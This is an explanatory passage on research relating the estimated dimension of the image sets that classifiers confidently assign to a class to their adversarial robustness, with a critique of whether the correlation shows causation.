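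For most of their experiments, they counted an image as confidently classified if the network gave the class a probability above 90%. To sample the set, they started from random noise and adjusted the pixels to raise that probability, stopping once it passed 90%. They then estimated the dimension of the samples in two ways:

- The participation ratio counts the directions in which the samples vary substantially. It is the square of the sum of the variances along the samples' main axes, divided by the sum of their squares. Ten equal variances give 10, while one variance of 1 and nine of 0.1 give 3.3.
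- The two-nearest-neighbour method compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. These distances tend to be more alike in higher dimensions. With a limited number of samples, the estimate is too low.

The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with no robust accuracy, compared with about 10 for real images of a class. The other method gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for real images. On ImageNet, an ordinary network had a participation ratio of over 130,000, compared with about 20 for real images. Salvatore and colleagues found similar gaps in CLIP, which matches images with text descriptions. Its estimated dimensions were about as high for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

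They then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks and reported a clear negative correlation between dimension and robust accuracy, measured with AutoAttack at an l-infinity radius of eight brightness levels. The most robust networks had participation ratios of about 250, still far above those of real images. Random samples from the confident sets usually looked like noise, but in the most robust networks, samples from a few of the lowest-dimensional classes showed recognisable animals.

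In a network with 43% robust accuracy, the participation ratio was still between 1,397 and 3,016, depending on the class. For some classes, robust accuracy can therefore rise a lot while the dimension hardly falls.

Salvatore and colleagues also predicted that lower-dimensional sets would be farther from a random image. In a simplified model, where the confident set is an ellipsoid with d dimensions inside a space of D dimensions, the average squared distance to it is approximately

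(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the typical radius of the ellipsoid. With 3,072 dimensions in total and a 20-dimensional ellipsoid of the size they used, this gives 509, a distance of about 22.6. In their simulation, the squared distance fell to about 50 when the ellipsoid had the full number of dimensions. This is still a distance of 7.1, about four times the longest change an ordinary CIFAR-10 attack allows. The trained networks followed the predicted trend, with squared distances of about 600 for the lowest-dimensional sets and close to zero for the highest. Starting from natural images gave similar distances.

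These correlations could arise because fragility raises the measured dimension, so they don't establish that high dimension causes fragility. If a tiny change is enough to make a network confidently classify noise as a cat, the sampling method stops almost where it started, and the samples are still nearly random noise, which varies in almost all 3,072 directions. With a robust network, the method has to change the noise much more, which gives the samples more in common and lowers their participation ratio.

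The word "dimension" is also slightly misleading here. The probabilities vary continuously with the image, so if a network gives an image a probability above 90%, it does the same for every image close enough to it. The full set of such images therefore has all 3,072 dimensions for every network, however robust, but networks differ in how the samples spread out.

A network can be robust even when the dimensions of its categories are far from those of human categories. Suppose it labels everything within the attack radius of each natural image correctly and labels everything else "cat". Its robust accuracy is 100%, even though its set of cats fills nearly the whole space. Salvatore and colleagues suggest that robustness is impossible without bringing these dimensions closer together, which is too strong as a strict requirement.

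The dimension hypothesis can complement the account based on stretching. If a network stretches distances little compared with its margin, the regions it confidently assigns to other classes stay away from each photograph, however it classifies noise elsewhere. The dimension hypothesis adds that a network's behavior on noise may indicate how it behaves near photographs. Training a network to be unsure about noise without making it any smoother around photographs could separate the two explanations. Its robust accuracy should rise if high dimension is the cause, but stay the same if the cause is stretching near photographs.
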